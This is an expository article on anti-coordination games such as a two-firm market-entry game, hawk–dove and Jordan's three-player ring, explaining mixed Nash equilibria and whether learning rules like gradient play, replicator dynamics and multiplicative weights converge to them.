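# Anti-coordination games and the stability of learning at mixed Nash equilibria

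## Anti-coordination games, mixed equilibria and what stability means

In an anti-coordination game, a player's best reply is to choose differently from the players whose choices affect their payoff. For example, when two drivers meet at a single-lane bridge, each does best to go if the other waits and to wait if the other goes. Game theorists call a harsher version of this problem chicken, and biologists call it the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a resource. These games often have an equilibrium in which every player randomises. Much of the theory of learning in games is about whether players who adjust their behaviour gradually would ever settle at such an equilibrium.

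In the simplest case, two firms must each enter one of two markets, North or South. A firm alone in its market earns 1. If both enter the same market, they compete the profit away and earn 0.

| | Firm 2: North | Firm 2: South |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: North** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1: South** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Firm 1's payoff comes first in each cell. Anti-coordination also extends to many players. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) models players on a network, where a player's payoff falls as more neighbours choose the same action as that player.

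### The mixed equilibrium

A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action a player has. With two actions a single number is enough, so let x₁ be the probability that firm 1 enters North and x₂ the probability that firm 2 does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, at which no player could raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, with uᵢ for player i's expected payoff, x₋ᵢ for everyone else's strategies and stars for the equilibrium:

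uᵢ(xᵢ\*, x₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ\*) for every xᵢ.

The table shows two equilibria of the market game. In each, one firm enters North, the other enters South, and neither gains by switching. Finding the equilibrium in which the firms randomise takes a little algebra.

Suppose firm 2 enters North with probability x₂. Then firm 1 earns 1 − x₂ on average in North, since that is the chance of finding it empty, and x₂ on average in South. If firm 1 enters North with probability x₁, its expected payoff is

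x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₂ = x₂ + x₁(1 − 2x₂).

Firm 1's best reply depends on the sign of 1 − 2x₂. When x₂ is below 1/2, its payoff rises with x₁, so it should enter North for certain. When x₂ is above 1/2, it should enter South for certain. When x₂ is exactly 1/2, the term containing x₁ is zero and firm 1 earns 1/2 whatever it does, so every x₁, including 1/2, is a best reply. By the same algebra, x₂ = 1/2 is a best reply to x₁ = 1/2, so (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, takes the same steps for Matching Pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to differ.

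No other equilibrium of the market game involves randomising. If x₂ is not 1/2, firm 1 has one best market and enters it for certain, so firm 2 does best to enter the other market for certain.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, prove in general that a set of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the other players' strategies. If one action in the mixture had a lower expected payoff than another, the player could gain by shifting probability away from it. An equilibrium is *completely mixed* if every player gives every action positive probability. All of a player's actions must then have the same expected payoff, which is called the indifference condition.

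### What holds a player at the mixture?

Indifference makes the equilibrium easy to compute, but it also means that a firm's own payoffs give it no reason to stay at its equilibrium mixture. Suppose firm 2 stays at 1/2 and firm 1 drifts from 1/2 to 0.7. Firm 1 still earns 1/2, but firm 2 now expects 0.3 in North and 0.7 in South, so it has a reason to abandon its own mixture. Firm 1's probability of 1/2 matters only for keeping firm 2 indifferent.

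Suppose firm 1 earns 2, instead of 1, when it is alone in North. In the mixed equilibrium, firm 1 still enters North with probability 1/2, even though North is now worth more to it, because firm 2's payoffs have not changed and firm 1 must keep firm 2 indifferent. Firm 2's probability of entering North, x₂, changes instead. Firm 1 is indifferent when 2(1 − x₂) = x₂, which gives x₂ = 2/3. Osborne and Rubinstein give a similar example, in which a soldier on night guard may sleep and an officer may inspect. A harsher punishment leaves the soldier's equilibrium probability of sleeping unchanged and lowers the officer's probability of inspecting.

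Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, ask why a player would adopt exactly the strategy that makes the opponents indifferent, without access to the opponents' payoffs. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, had already described the dilemma this creates for a theory of learning. If players maximise their payoffs exactly, they will randomise only when their beliefs about the others are exactly the equilibrium ones. If players may fall slightly short of the maximum, then near the equilibrium any mixture over the same actions is good enough. In both cases, the payoffs do not single out the right probabilities.

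On a common reading, x₁ = 1/2 describes a large population of firms in the role of firm 1, half of which always enter North and half South, with chance deciding which firm meets which. Osborne treats this reading as equivalent to the one in which each firm randomises. It removes the need for a manager to toss a coin, but the puzzle remains. If the population's split drifted to 70–30 while the opposing population stayed at 50–50, all its firms would earn the same, so none would have a reason to switch back.

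(1/2, 1/2) is still an equilibrium, since the definition requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Whether players would reach it is a separate question. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) remark in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that converging to equilibrium is a more demanding requirement than being in it.

### Learning rules and gradient play

To ask about arrival, one needs an account of how strategies change. A *learning rule* says how a player's mixed strategy changes in response to payoffs or play. Most of the theory states such rules as differential equations, in which time runs continuously and the equation gives the speed and direction of change at each moment:

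dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ, pᵢ).

Here xᵢ is player i's whole list of probabilities, and the payoff vector pᵢ lists what each of the player's actions would earn on average against the others' current strategies. For firm 1 in the market game, p₁ = (1 − x₂, x₂). The function fᵢ is the learning rule, which must keep the entries of xᵢ nonnegative and summing to 1.

The question is interesting only if f is restricted in some way, because the rule "move straight towards the equilibrium", dx/dt = x\* − x, succeeds in any game with a single equilibrium. To follow that rule, a player must work out x\*, which requires knowing everybody's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell call a rule *uncoupled* if it does not depend on the other players' payoff functions.

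The rule that will serve as the main example is *gradient play*. In words, a player shifts probability towards the actions that currently pay more, at a speed proportional to their advantage, and stops at the boundary where a probability would turn negative. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, write it as

dxᵢ/dt = Π[xᵢ + pᵢ] − xᵢ,

where Π[·] replaces a list of numbers by the nearest proper list of probabilities. The name comes from calculus: pᵢ is the gradient of player i's expected payoff with respect to their own strategy, which is to say the direction of steepest improvement.

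Suppose, for example, that firm 1 enters each market with probability 0.5 and firm 2 enters North with probability 0.4. Then p₁ = (0.6, 0.4), and adding it to firm 1's strategy gives (1.1, 0.9). The nearest pair of probabilities that sums to 1 is (0.6, 0.4), which we get by taking 0.5 off each number. Subtracting firm 1's current strategy, (0.5, 0.5), gives (0.1, −0.1). Firm 1's probability of entering North is therefore rising at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, and its probability of entering South is falling at the same rate.

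### Deviations and the linear approximation

Since the question is what happens near the equilibrium, it is convenient to measure from there. Let y₁ = x₁ − 1/2 and y₂ = x₂ − 1/2 be the two firms' deviations, both 0 at the mixed equilibrium. In the numerical case y₂ was −0.1 and y₁ was rising at 0.1, and the same relation holds generally while the firms are away from the boundary:

dy₁/dt = −y₂, dy₂/dt = −y₁.

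If firm 2 leans towards North, firm 1 moves towards South, and the other way round. The *coupling* is the number a in dy/dt = a·y′, where y is a player's deviation and y′ is the deviation of the player they respond to. It is negative for a player who wants to mismatch and positive for one who wants to match. Its size depends on both the payoffs and the rule. For example, doubling every payoff in the table would change the coupling from −1 to −2.

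These equations are linear, meaning that each rate of change is a sum of constants times deviations. Most rules do not give linear equations, and for them one uses an approximation. Take replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory under which an action's probability grows in proportion to that probability times the action's advantage over the player's average payoff. For firm 1 it gives

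dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)(1 − 2x₂), which in deviations is dy₁/dt = −y₂/2 + 2y₁²y₂.

When both deviations are 0.1, the first term is −0.05 and the second is 0.002. When both are 0.01, the first term is 2,500 times the size of the second. Close enough to the equilibrium, we can therefore drop the second term and keep dy₁/dt = −y₂/2, where the coupling is −1/2. This step is called linearisation, and it works for any smooth rule. With several players, we collect the deviations into a list y and the couplings into a square table of numbers, the matrix A, and write the approximation as dy/dt = Ay.

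### Eigenvalues and local stability

For a single deviation y, the linear equation is dy/dt = λy, with solution y(t) = y(0)·e^(λt). If λ = −1, the deviation halves about every 0.69 units of time and dies away. If λ = 1, it doubles in the same time.

With several deviations, each player's motion depends on the others', so the outcome is harder to predict. It helps to look for directions along which the system behaves as if it had only one variable. Take the system dy₁/dt = −2y₁ + y₂, dy₂/dt = y₁ − 2y₂, chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. Equal deviations stay equal and shrink at rate 1, while opposite deviations stay opposite and shrink at rate 3. These two directions are the eigenvectors of the system's matrix, and −1 and −3 are its *eigenvalues*. Any starting point is the sum of a piece along each direction, and each piece shrinks at its own rate. For instance, (0.1, 0) is (0.05, 0.05)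 plus (0.05, −0.05).

If one of the eigenvalues were positive, the piece along its direction would grow and eventually dominate, however small it was at the start. A point with some shrinking and some growing directions is called a saddle. The mixed equilibrium of the market game is a saddle under gradient play.

Under dy₁/dt = −y₂, dy₂/dt = y₁, the point (y₁, y₂) circles the origin at a constant distance, so its direction from the origin keeps changing. The eigenvalues are complex numbers, here i and −i, where i is the square root of −1. Tewari (2002), in *Modern Control Design*, shows that the real part sets the rate of decay or growth and the imaginary part sets the oscillation. With eigenvalues −0.1 ± i the point spirals inwards, and each full turn, which takes about 6.3 units of time, cuts its distance from the origin to roughly 53 per cent. With 0.1 ± i it spirals outwards, and each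 turn multiplies the distance by about 1.9.

An equilibrium is *locally stable* under a learning rule if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. It is *exponentially stable* if, in addition, the distance shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential. Under the *eigenvalue test*, the linearised system is exponentially stable exactly when every eigenvalue of its matrix has negative real part. Toonsi and Shamma (2025) state that the equilibrium is then also locally exponentially stable under the original nonlinear rule. A single eigenvalue with positive real part makes the equilibrium unstable.

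When the largest real part of the eigenvalues is zero, the linear approximation does not determine whether the equilibrium is stable. For example, dy/dt = −y³ and dy/dt = y³ both have the linear approximation dy/dt = 0, but play returns to the equilibrium under the first and leaves it under the second. Under the first, the equilibrium is locally stable but not exponentially stable, and the return is slow. A deviation of 0.1 takes 150 units of time to halve.

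The test also covers only the neighbourhood of the equilibrium. *Global* convergence means convergence from every starting point. Local and global convergence coincide for linear systems, as Stengel notes in *Stability*, but can differ for nonlinear ones. Under dy/dt = −y + 16y³, the eigenvalue at 0 is −1 and a deviation of 0.2 dies away, but a deviation of 0.3 grows. Hart and Mas-Colell study games with a single equilibrium, and require both convergence from any initial condition and eigenvalues with negative real parts at the equilibrium. In the market game, gradient play cannot converge globally to (1/2, 1/2), because firms that start in separate markets stay there. The open question in such a game is whether play converges from starting points near the equilibrium.

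### Three things "convergence" can mean

Differential equations of this kind track the players' mixed strategies, the probabilities with which they intend to take each action. Someone watching the firms sees only their actions, so convergence of the strategies can be confused with convergence of the actions.

*Convergence of mixed strategies* means that the probabilities themselves approach the equilibrium, so that x₁(t) and x₂(t) both tend to 1/2.

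*Convergence of long-run frequencies* means that the share of past rounds in which each player took each action approaches the equilibrium probabilities. It does not determine what the players intend in any one round.

*Convergence of realised play* means that from some round on, the players repeat the same choices. This cannot happen while players keep to a completely mixed equilibrium. For example, two firms that both mix at 1/2 forever will keep switching markets, and will choose the same market in about half of all rounds.

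If the players' mixed strategies converge, so do the frequencies of their actions, by the law of large numbers. The converse is false, as an example from Fudenberg and Kreps shows. Two players earn 0 if they choose the same action. If they differ, the one who took the first action earns 2 and the other earns 1. (Fudenberg and Kreps call it a battle of the sexes, but it is an anti-coordination game in the sense used here.) At the mixed equilibrium, each player takes the first action with probability 2/3 and expects to earn 2/3 per round. Suppose both players start with identical beliefs and follow *fictitious play*, a rule under which each player best-replies to the opponent's past frequencies. They make the same choice in the first round, update in the same way, and so make the same choice in every later round. The frequencies tend to the equilibrium values of 2/3 and 1/3, but both players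 earn 0 in every round.

Fudenberg and Kreps concluded that frequencies are the wrong test of whether players have learned a mixed equilibrium, and proposed convergence of intended behaviour instead. Hart and Mas-Colell, however, study both period-by-period behaviour and long-run frequencies in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. From here on, "convergence" means convergence of mixed strategies unless qualified.

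## Two players who want to differ

Near the mixed equilibrium of the market game, gradient play gives dy₁/dt = −y₂ and dy₂/dt = −y₁. To solve these equations, add and subtract them. Let S = y₁ + y₂ be the firms' common lean towards North, and let D = y₁ − y₂ be the gap between them. Then

dS/dt = −y₂ − y₁ = −S,

dD/dt = −y₂ + y₁ = D.

The common lean shrinks at rate 1, the gap grows at rate 1, and neither affects the other. The eigenvalues are therefore −1 and +1, so the equilibrium is a saddle.

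Suppose firm 1 starts at 0.51 and firm 2 at 0.49. The common lean is 0 and the gap is 0.02, so firm 1's deviation is 0.01·e^t. It reaches 0.1 at t ≈ 2.3 and 0.5 at t = ln 50 ≈ 3.9, when the linear system is at (1, 0), with firm 1 certain to choose North and firm 2 certain to choose South. Gradient play approaches this corner more slowly. Once the gap exceeds 1/2, at t = ln 25 ≈ 3.2, the projection Π cuts off the part of each step that would carry a probability past 0 or 1. From then on, each firm's remaining distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). At t ≈ 3.9 the firms are at (0.875, 0.125) and still moving toward (1, 0).

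If both firms start at 0.6, the gap between them stays at 0. Each firm's deviation from 0.5 is 0.1·e^(−t), so both firms are at 0.55 after 0.69 units of time and at 0.51 after 2.3.

Most starting points combine the two motions. From (0.61, 0.59), the firms first approach the equilibrium as their common lean shrinks. They come closest after about 1.15 units of time, at roughly (0.563, 0.5), and then move towards (1, 0). Firm 2 ends up in South even though it started with a lean towards North. The gap passes 1/2 at t = 3.2, the same time as from (0.51, 0.49), because the common lean has no effect on it. Play returns to (1/2, 1/2) only if x₁ and x₂ are exactly equal at the start, which has probability zero for a random starting point.

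The payoffs explain the difference. At (0.51, 0.49), firm 1 expects 0.51 in North and 0.49 in South, while firm 2 expects the reverse. Firm 1 therefore shifts further toward North and firm 2 further toward South, and each shift increases the other firm's incentive to continue. At (0.6, 0.6), both firms expect 0.4 in North and 0.6 in South, so both shift toward South, and the incentive to shift disappears as they approach (0.5, 0.5).

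### Coordination games and matching pennies

The same calculation works for any pair of couplings. If dy₁/dt = a·y₂ and dy₂/dt = b·y₁, differentiating the first equation gives d²y₁/dt² = ab·y₁. A solution of the form e^(λt) must have λ² = ab, so for nonzero ab the sign of the product determines whether λ is real or imaginary. In the market game a = b = −1, so the product is 1 and λ = ±1. Couplings of a = b = 1 would give the same product and eigenvalues.

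When both couplings are positive, the game is a coordination game, in which both players want to match. Renaming firm 2's actions turns the market game into a coordination game without changing anything the firms do. Let A mean North for firm 1 and South for firm 2, and let B mean the other market for each firm.

| | Firm 2: A (South) | Firm 2: B (North) |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: A (North)** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
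| **Firm 1: B (South)** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

With firm 2's actions renamed, both firms want to choose the same letter. Firm 2's deviation changes sign, so the equations become dy₁/dt = y₂ and dy₂/dt = y₁, and the growing direction is the one in which both firms lean towards the same letter. Gradient play does not depend on the names of actions, so the firms move exactly as before. The mixed equilibrium of a two-player anti-coordination game is therefore unstable in the same way as the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2023) summarises the existing literature on coordination games as finding that populations reach a pure equilibrium from almost any starting point. *Games with the Total Bandwagon Property* (Honda, 2015) uses the same renaming to extend a class of two-player coordination games to anti-coordination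 games, including hawk–dove.

Renaming cannot turn matching pennies into a coordination game. Player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, so the two-player network has one coordinating and one anti-coordinating player. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the equations are dy₁/dt = y₂ and dy₂/dt = −y₁. Renaming one player's actions flips the sign of both couplings, which swaps the roles of matcher and mismatcher but leaves the product of the couplings at −1. The eigenvalues are +i and −i, as in the earlier example of circling. From (0.6, 0.5), play passes through (0.5, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) and returns to its start. Near the equilibrium, the linear equations describe gradient play exactly, so there are no dropped terms that could turn the circle into a spiral.

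All of these games have the same mixed equilibrium, (1/2, 1/2). The indifference condition holds there whether both players want to match, both want to differ, or one wants to match and the other to differ, and only the couplings distinguish the cases. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. If a generic game with N players and m ≥ 3 actions each has a completely mixed equilibrium, the same strategies are an equilibrium of at least 2^(Nm) games that differ in more than the scaling of payoffs. With two players and three actions each, that is at least 64 games. Knowing that players are at such an equilibrium therefore reveals very little about what they want and nothing about whether they would stay there.

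### Why a single population settles

Evolutionary biology seems to contradict all this. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that when nothing distinguishes the two contestants, evolution is likely to produce a mixed strategy. Their criterion was the *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS), a strategy such that, if the whole population adopts it, no rare mutant can do better. Write E(z, x) for the expected payoff of strategy z against strategy x. Then x is an ESS if, for every other strategy z, one of the following holds:

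- E(x, x) > E(z, x), so the mutant does worse against the residents;
- E(x, x) = E(z, x) and E(x, z) > E(z, z), so the mutant does equally well against residents but worse than they do against other mutants.

The mixture of 1/2 passes the test in the market game. A mutant that enters North with probability q earns 1/2 against residents, as residents do. Against mutants, a resident earns 1/2 and another mutant earns 2q(1 − q), which is less than 1/2 unless q = 1/2. For example, mutants with q = 0.6 earn 0.48 against each other, because they enter the same market more often.

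The test has a counterpart in gradient play. Suppose all firms belong to one population, that chance pairs them up, and that a share x of them enter North. The payoff vector is (1 − x, x), so adding it to the population's strategy (x, 1 − x) gives (1, 1). The nearest pair of probabilities is (1/2, 1/2). Gradient play is therefore

dx/dt = 1/2 − x

from every starting point, and the population always returns to the mixture.

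A single population follows the two-firm system with y₁ and y₂ forced to be equal, because its one share, x, serves as both players' strategy. The positive eigenvalue amplifies only differences between the players, so it has no effect here, and the population can move only along the direction in which deviations from equilibrium shrink. With two populations, such as incumbents who always meet entrants, the shares can differ, and even the smallest difference between them will grow.

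The hawk–dove game works the same way. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) illustrates it with a buyer and a seller haggling over a house. Two doves each give way a little and earn 1. A hawk, who insists on a better price, earns 1 + g against a dove, who earns 1 − g, where g lies between 0 and 1. Two hawks usually fail to agree and earn 0. In the mixed equilibrium each player is a hawk with probability g. A hawk's advantage over a dove is g minus the opponent's probability of being a hawk, so gradient play gives a coupling of −1/2 for every value of g. The eigenvalues are +1/2 and −1/2 with two populations and just −1/2 with one.

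The contrast does not depend on gradient play or the linear approximation. Call a rule *monotone* if the share of an action rises exactly when that action has a higher payoff than the alternative. If more than a fraction g of buyers are hawks and fewer than a fraction g of sellers are, hawks have the higher payoff among buyers and doves have it among sellers. Under any monotone rule, the share of hawks then rises among buyers and falls among sellers, so the populations keep separating. In one population, a share of hawks above g gives doves the higher payoff, and the share falls back. Arigapudi and colleagues report as established that two populations reach a pure equilibrium from almost any starting point and that one population reaches the mixed equilibrium.

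They also point out that the gap can open because players can make their behaviour depend on their role, and that the number of populations does not really matter. Two-population play is essentially equivalent to one population choosing among four strategies: hawk in both roles, dove in both roles, hawk only as player 1, and hawk only as player 2.

### Evolutionary stability with roles

Any visible difference between contestants can determine their roles, even one that has no effect on payoffs, such as which animal reached a territory first. Selten (1978) showed in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* that if the two contestants are always in different roles and can condition their behaviour on those roles, an ESS never involves randomising.

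Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in a set of lecture notes. A strategy is now a pair (x, y), where x is the animal's behaviour in role 1 and y its behaviour in role 2. Suppose the residents play (x, y) and some other behaviour y″ does just as well as y in role 2 against x. A mutant that plays (x, y″) then earns as much against residents as they earn against each other, so the first ESS condition fails. To be an ESS, the residents' strategy must therefore meet the second condition, which requires residents to do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

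A mixed equilibrium cannot be an ESS when players can condition their behaviour on their role. Suppose residents play x in role 1 and y in role 2, while mutants play x in role 1 and y″ in role 2, where y″ does as well as y against x. When the opponent is a mutant, residents and mutants earn the same payoff in role 1 because they behave identically. They also earn the same payoff in role 2 because the opponent plays x. Selection therefore does not remove the mutants, so (x, y) can be an ESS only if each part is strictly better than every alternative against the other part. A mixed strategy cannot meet this condition, because at equilibrium it does only as well as each of the actions it mixes.

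In the market game without roles, the 0.6 mutants did worse because they collided with each other in North. With roles, a mutant that favours North only when it is player 2 meets player 1s who behave as before, so it no longer loses payoff from the collisions that kept the single population at 1/2.

Two pure conventions survive, one in which player 1 takes North and one in which player 2 does. In hawk–dove, Maynard Smith used the name "bourgeois" for the convention in which one role, typically the owner of a territory, plays hawk. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that, when roles do not affect payoffs, the patterns of joint behaviour that an ESS can produce are exactly those of the strict, symmetric correlated equilibria of the original game. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a private signal and does best by following it,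 and the equilibrium is strict if every alternative does worse. Here nature provides the signal when it assigns the roles.

### More than two actions

With more than two actions, "choose differently" needs a more precise definition. A symmetric two-player game has the total bandwagon property, which Honda studies, if every best reply to a mixed strategy is one of the actions in that mixture. A natural condition for anti-coordination is the reverse, that every *worst* reply to a mixed strategy is one of the actions in the mixture. For example, an entrant choosing among three markets does worst in the most crowded one, which always has somebody in it.

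Such a game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and it is completely mixed. In any symmetric equilibrium, all the actions in use are best replies. By the condition, all the worst replies are also in use, so the best and worst payoffs are equal. Every action is therefore a worst reply, and so every action is in use. If there were two such equilibria, all actions would have equal payoffs at both, and therefore everywhere on the straight line through them. That line would meet the boundary at an equilibrium with an unused action, which is impossible.

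Kojima and Takahashi, in *Anti-Coordination Games and Dynamic Stability* (2007), study the stability of equilibrium in single-population games of this kind. In the three-market game, the payoff of market i is 1 − xᵢ. Under gradient play, adding payoffs to shares gives (1, 1, 1), which projects to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so dxᵢ/dt = 1/3 − xᵢ. A population split 50–30–20 therefore moves straight towards equal thirds. Two separate populations in the same game would drift apart near that point, as the two firms do.

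### Revising from small samples

With two populations, the instability of the mixed equilibrium depends on the learning rule. Monotone rules assume that the action with the higher payoff always becomes more common, which is a strong assumption if people see only a few past encounters. Arigapudi and colleagues study populations in which agents leave at a constant rate and new agents replace them. In one of their models, called action sampling, each newcomer observes k members of the opposing population and permanently adopts the best reply to that sample.

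Let w(p) be the share of newcomers who become hawks when a share p of the opposing population are hawks. If time is measured so that agents leave at rate 1, the share of hawks in population 1 obeys dp₁/dt = w(p₂) − p₁. Near a state with the same share in both populations, the deviations follow

dy₁/dt = a·y₂ − y₁, dy₂/dt = a·y₁ − y₂,

where a is the slope of w at that state. The new terms, −y₁ and −y₂, pull each population back towards the state. Since a is negative, the gap grows at rate |a| − 1, so the symmetric state is stable when |a| is below 1.

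If g is 0.25 and everyone samples three opponents, a newcomer becomes a hawk only after seeing three doves, so w(p) = (1 − p)³. The symmetric state has about 32 per cent hawks, the slope there is about −1.4, and the gap grows. If instead g is 0.1, a fifth of newcomers sample one opponent, and the rest know the true share of hawks, the symmetric state has one hawk in six. The well-informed all play dove at that share and still do after a small disturbance. Only the poorly informed fifth respond, so the slope is −0.2 and the gap shrinks.

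These examples follow the general pattern found by Arigapudi and colleagues. If all agents have the same sample size, of at least two, action sampling leads to a pure equilibrium from almost any start. If sample sizes vary, the symmetric state can be stable, even when most agents observe the opposing population perfectly. For some distributions of sample size, the populations reach a mixed state from every start except the pure equilibria themselves. The stable state resembles the mixed equilibrium but is not identical to it. In the example, one agent in six plays hawk in the stable state, compared with one in ten at the mixed equilibrium. Some rules with memory can hold players at the mixed equilibrium itself. Monotone rules predicted behavior well in two laboratory experiments with hawk–dove games, but participants could see the exact payoff of each action.

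### What the players gain by leaving

In the market game the firms do well to leave the mixed equilibrium, which pays each of them 1/2, for a pure one, which pays each of them 1. In terms of the deviations, each firm's expected payoff is

1/2 − 2y₁y₂.

The payoff is 0.48 at (0.6, 0.6) and 0.5002 at (0.51, 0.49). Near the equilibrium, it rises under gradient play at the rate 2(y₁² + y₂²), whichever way the firms are moving. Over the square of possible strategies, the payoff has a saddle point at (1/2, 1/2) and rises towards the two corners where the firms make different choices.

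The market game is a *potential game*, meaning that when one player changes strategy and the others don't, the player's gain equals the change in a single function shared by all players. Here that function is the common payoff. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in any potential game, a mixed equilibrium is a saddle of this function, among the actions the players use, unless all its second derivatives there are zero. This is because each player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so the function has no curvature when only one player's probabilities change. The matrix of second derivatives therefore has zeros along its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative.

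The mixed equilibrium is also poor by a harsher standard, because it gives each firm only what it could guarantee against a rival trying to harm it, even though the firms' interests coincide. A firm that enters each market with probability 1/2 earns 1/2 whatever its rival does, and a rival trying to harm it could hold it to 1/2. Piliouras and colleagues extend this to any number of players choosing among identical resources, where a player's cost is a power of the number of players using the same resource.

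In hawk–dove, moving from the mixed equilibrium to a pure one makes the dove worse off. With g = 1/2, each player gets 0.75 at the mixed equilibrium. At the pure equilibrium the hawk gets 1.5 and the dove gets 0.5, so the total payoff rises from 1.5 to 2. The dove loses for every g, because its payoff of 1 − g is less than the mixed payoff of 1 − g².

With many players, even finding a pure equilibrium can be difficult. Kun, Powers and Reyzin (2013), in *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings*, treat players as the nodes of a network and actions as colours, so a pure equilibrium is a colouring in which no node gains by changing colour. They identify cases where deciding whether a suitable colouring exists is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it quickly on every network.

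### Congestion games

Congestion games extend the market game to many players. Each player picks resources, such as roads or servers, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. In *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) studied a rule that repeatedly shrinks each action's probability according to its cost and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. They showed that this rule leads to pure equilibria in almost all congestion games with finitely many players.

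A broader literature on learning in these games covers every *no-regret* rule, meaning one that in the long run does at least as well on average as the best fixed action would have. Its guarantees apply to averages over time. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) stresses that the 2009 result applies to the players' actual strategies, and that the outcome can be much better than the general guarantee.

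Step size also matters. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) proved that players who take steps of constant size converge to exact Nash equilibria, and found that a close variant of the rule can instead cycle or behave chaotically. Gradient play in discrete steps illustrates how this can happen. With step size h, each step multiplies the firms' gap by 1 + h and their common lean by 1 − h. If h is 2.5, a common lean of 0.1 towards North becomes a lean of 0.15 towards South, and the next step overshoots by more. In a single large population, only the common lean can change. Piliouras and colleagues prove that large populations choosing among congested routes can become chaotic under standard rules with steps of ordinary size. In symmetric networks where delay grows as the p-th power of traffic, everyone can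 crowd onto one route and then the other, making the average delay as much as 2^p times the optimum.

Economists and computer scientists usually measure the cost of selfish behaviour by the *price of anarchy*, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For congestion games whose costs are straight lines with nonnegative coefficients, it is at most 5/2, and known examples reach that bound. Piliouras and colleagues show that, for a broad class of smooth learning rules, the set of starting points that lead to the bad equilibria in the standard examples has measure zero. Those equilibria are pure, but the designers of the examples chose costs that make every player exactly indifferent between the equilibrium action and the one they would take in a better outcome. In a three-player example, the bad equilibrium is the highest point of the cost landscape that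 the players descend. A slight change in the costs can make such an equilibrium stable, but only from a tiny set of starting points.

One of the paper's examples is the market game written in costs. Each player incurs a cost of ε if they choose the same action and ε² if they differ. At the mixed equilibrium, each player's expected cost is (ε + ε²)/2. With ε = 0.01, that is 50.5 times the optimal cost, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. Learning from almost any starting point ends at the optimum. The ratio deserves some suspicion because, as the paper emphasises, adding 1 to every cost would reduce it to about 1.005 without changing anyone's incentives.

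Their other two-player example shows that leaving the mixed equilibrium does not guarantee the best outcome. Each player has a cost of w + 1 if they choose the same action, where w is more than 1. If they choose different actions, each has a cost of 1 in one arrangement and w in the other. Both arrangements are stable. With w = 3, the mixed equilibrium has a cost of 3.25 for each player and is closer to the arrangement with cost 3 than to the one with cost 1. Under gradient play, one-eighth of starting points lead to the arrangement with cost 3.

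## Three players in a ring: Jordan's game

In the market game, the two firms leave their mixed equilibrium for a pure one and earn more there. With a third player, there may be no pure equilibrium. James Jordan's *Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Equilibria* (1993) contains the example that much of the later theory starts from.

Suppose that three firms each choose North or South, and that each has one rival who takes all its customers if the two meet. Firm 1 loses its customers to firm 2, firm 2 to firm 3, and firm 3 to firm 1. The rival gains nothing from the meeting, so a firm's payoff depends only on its own market and its rival's:

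| | Rival in North | Rival in South |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm in North** | 0 | 1 |
| **Firm in South** | 1 | 0 |

All three firms have the same payoff table, which Toonsi and Shamma write as M₁₂ = M₂₃ = M₃₁, where Mᵢⱼ is the matrix of player i's payoffs against player j. In the market game the two firms affect each other's payoffs, but here the firms form a ring in which each affects the payoff of one other firm and is affected by the third.

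### The only equilibrium

The game has no pure equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, firm 1 would be in a different market from firm 2, and firm 2 in a different market from firm 3. With only two markets, firms 1 and 3 would then be in the same one, and firm 3 would want to move. The same argument works for any odd number of players, because the market must change at every step round the ring, and an odd number of changes between two markets cannot end at the starting one. In Kun and colleagues' version of the three-player case, a directed cycle of three nodes has no stable colouring with two colours.

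Suppose that some firm enters a market for certain. The firm that wants to avoid it then has a single best reply, which is to enter the other market for certain. The same goes for the next firm round the ring, so all three choose for certain, which the previous argument excludes. Every firm must therefore randomise. A firm does so only if it is indifferent between the markets, which requires the firm it wants to avoid to enter North with probability 1/2. Since every firm is one that another wants to avoid, the only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), where each firm expects to earn 1/2.

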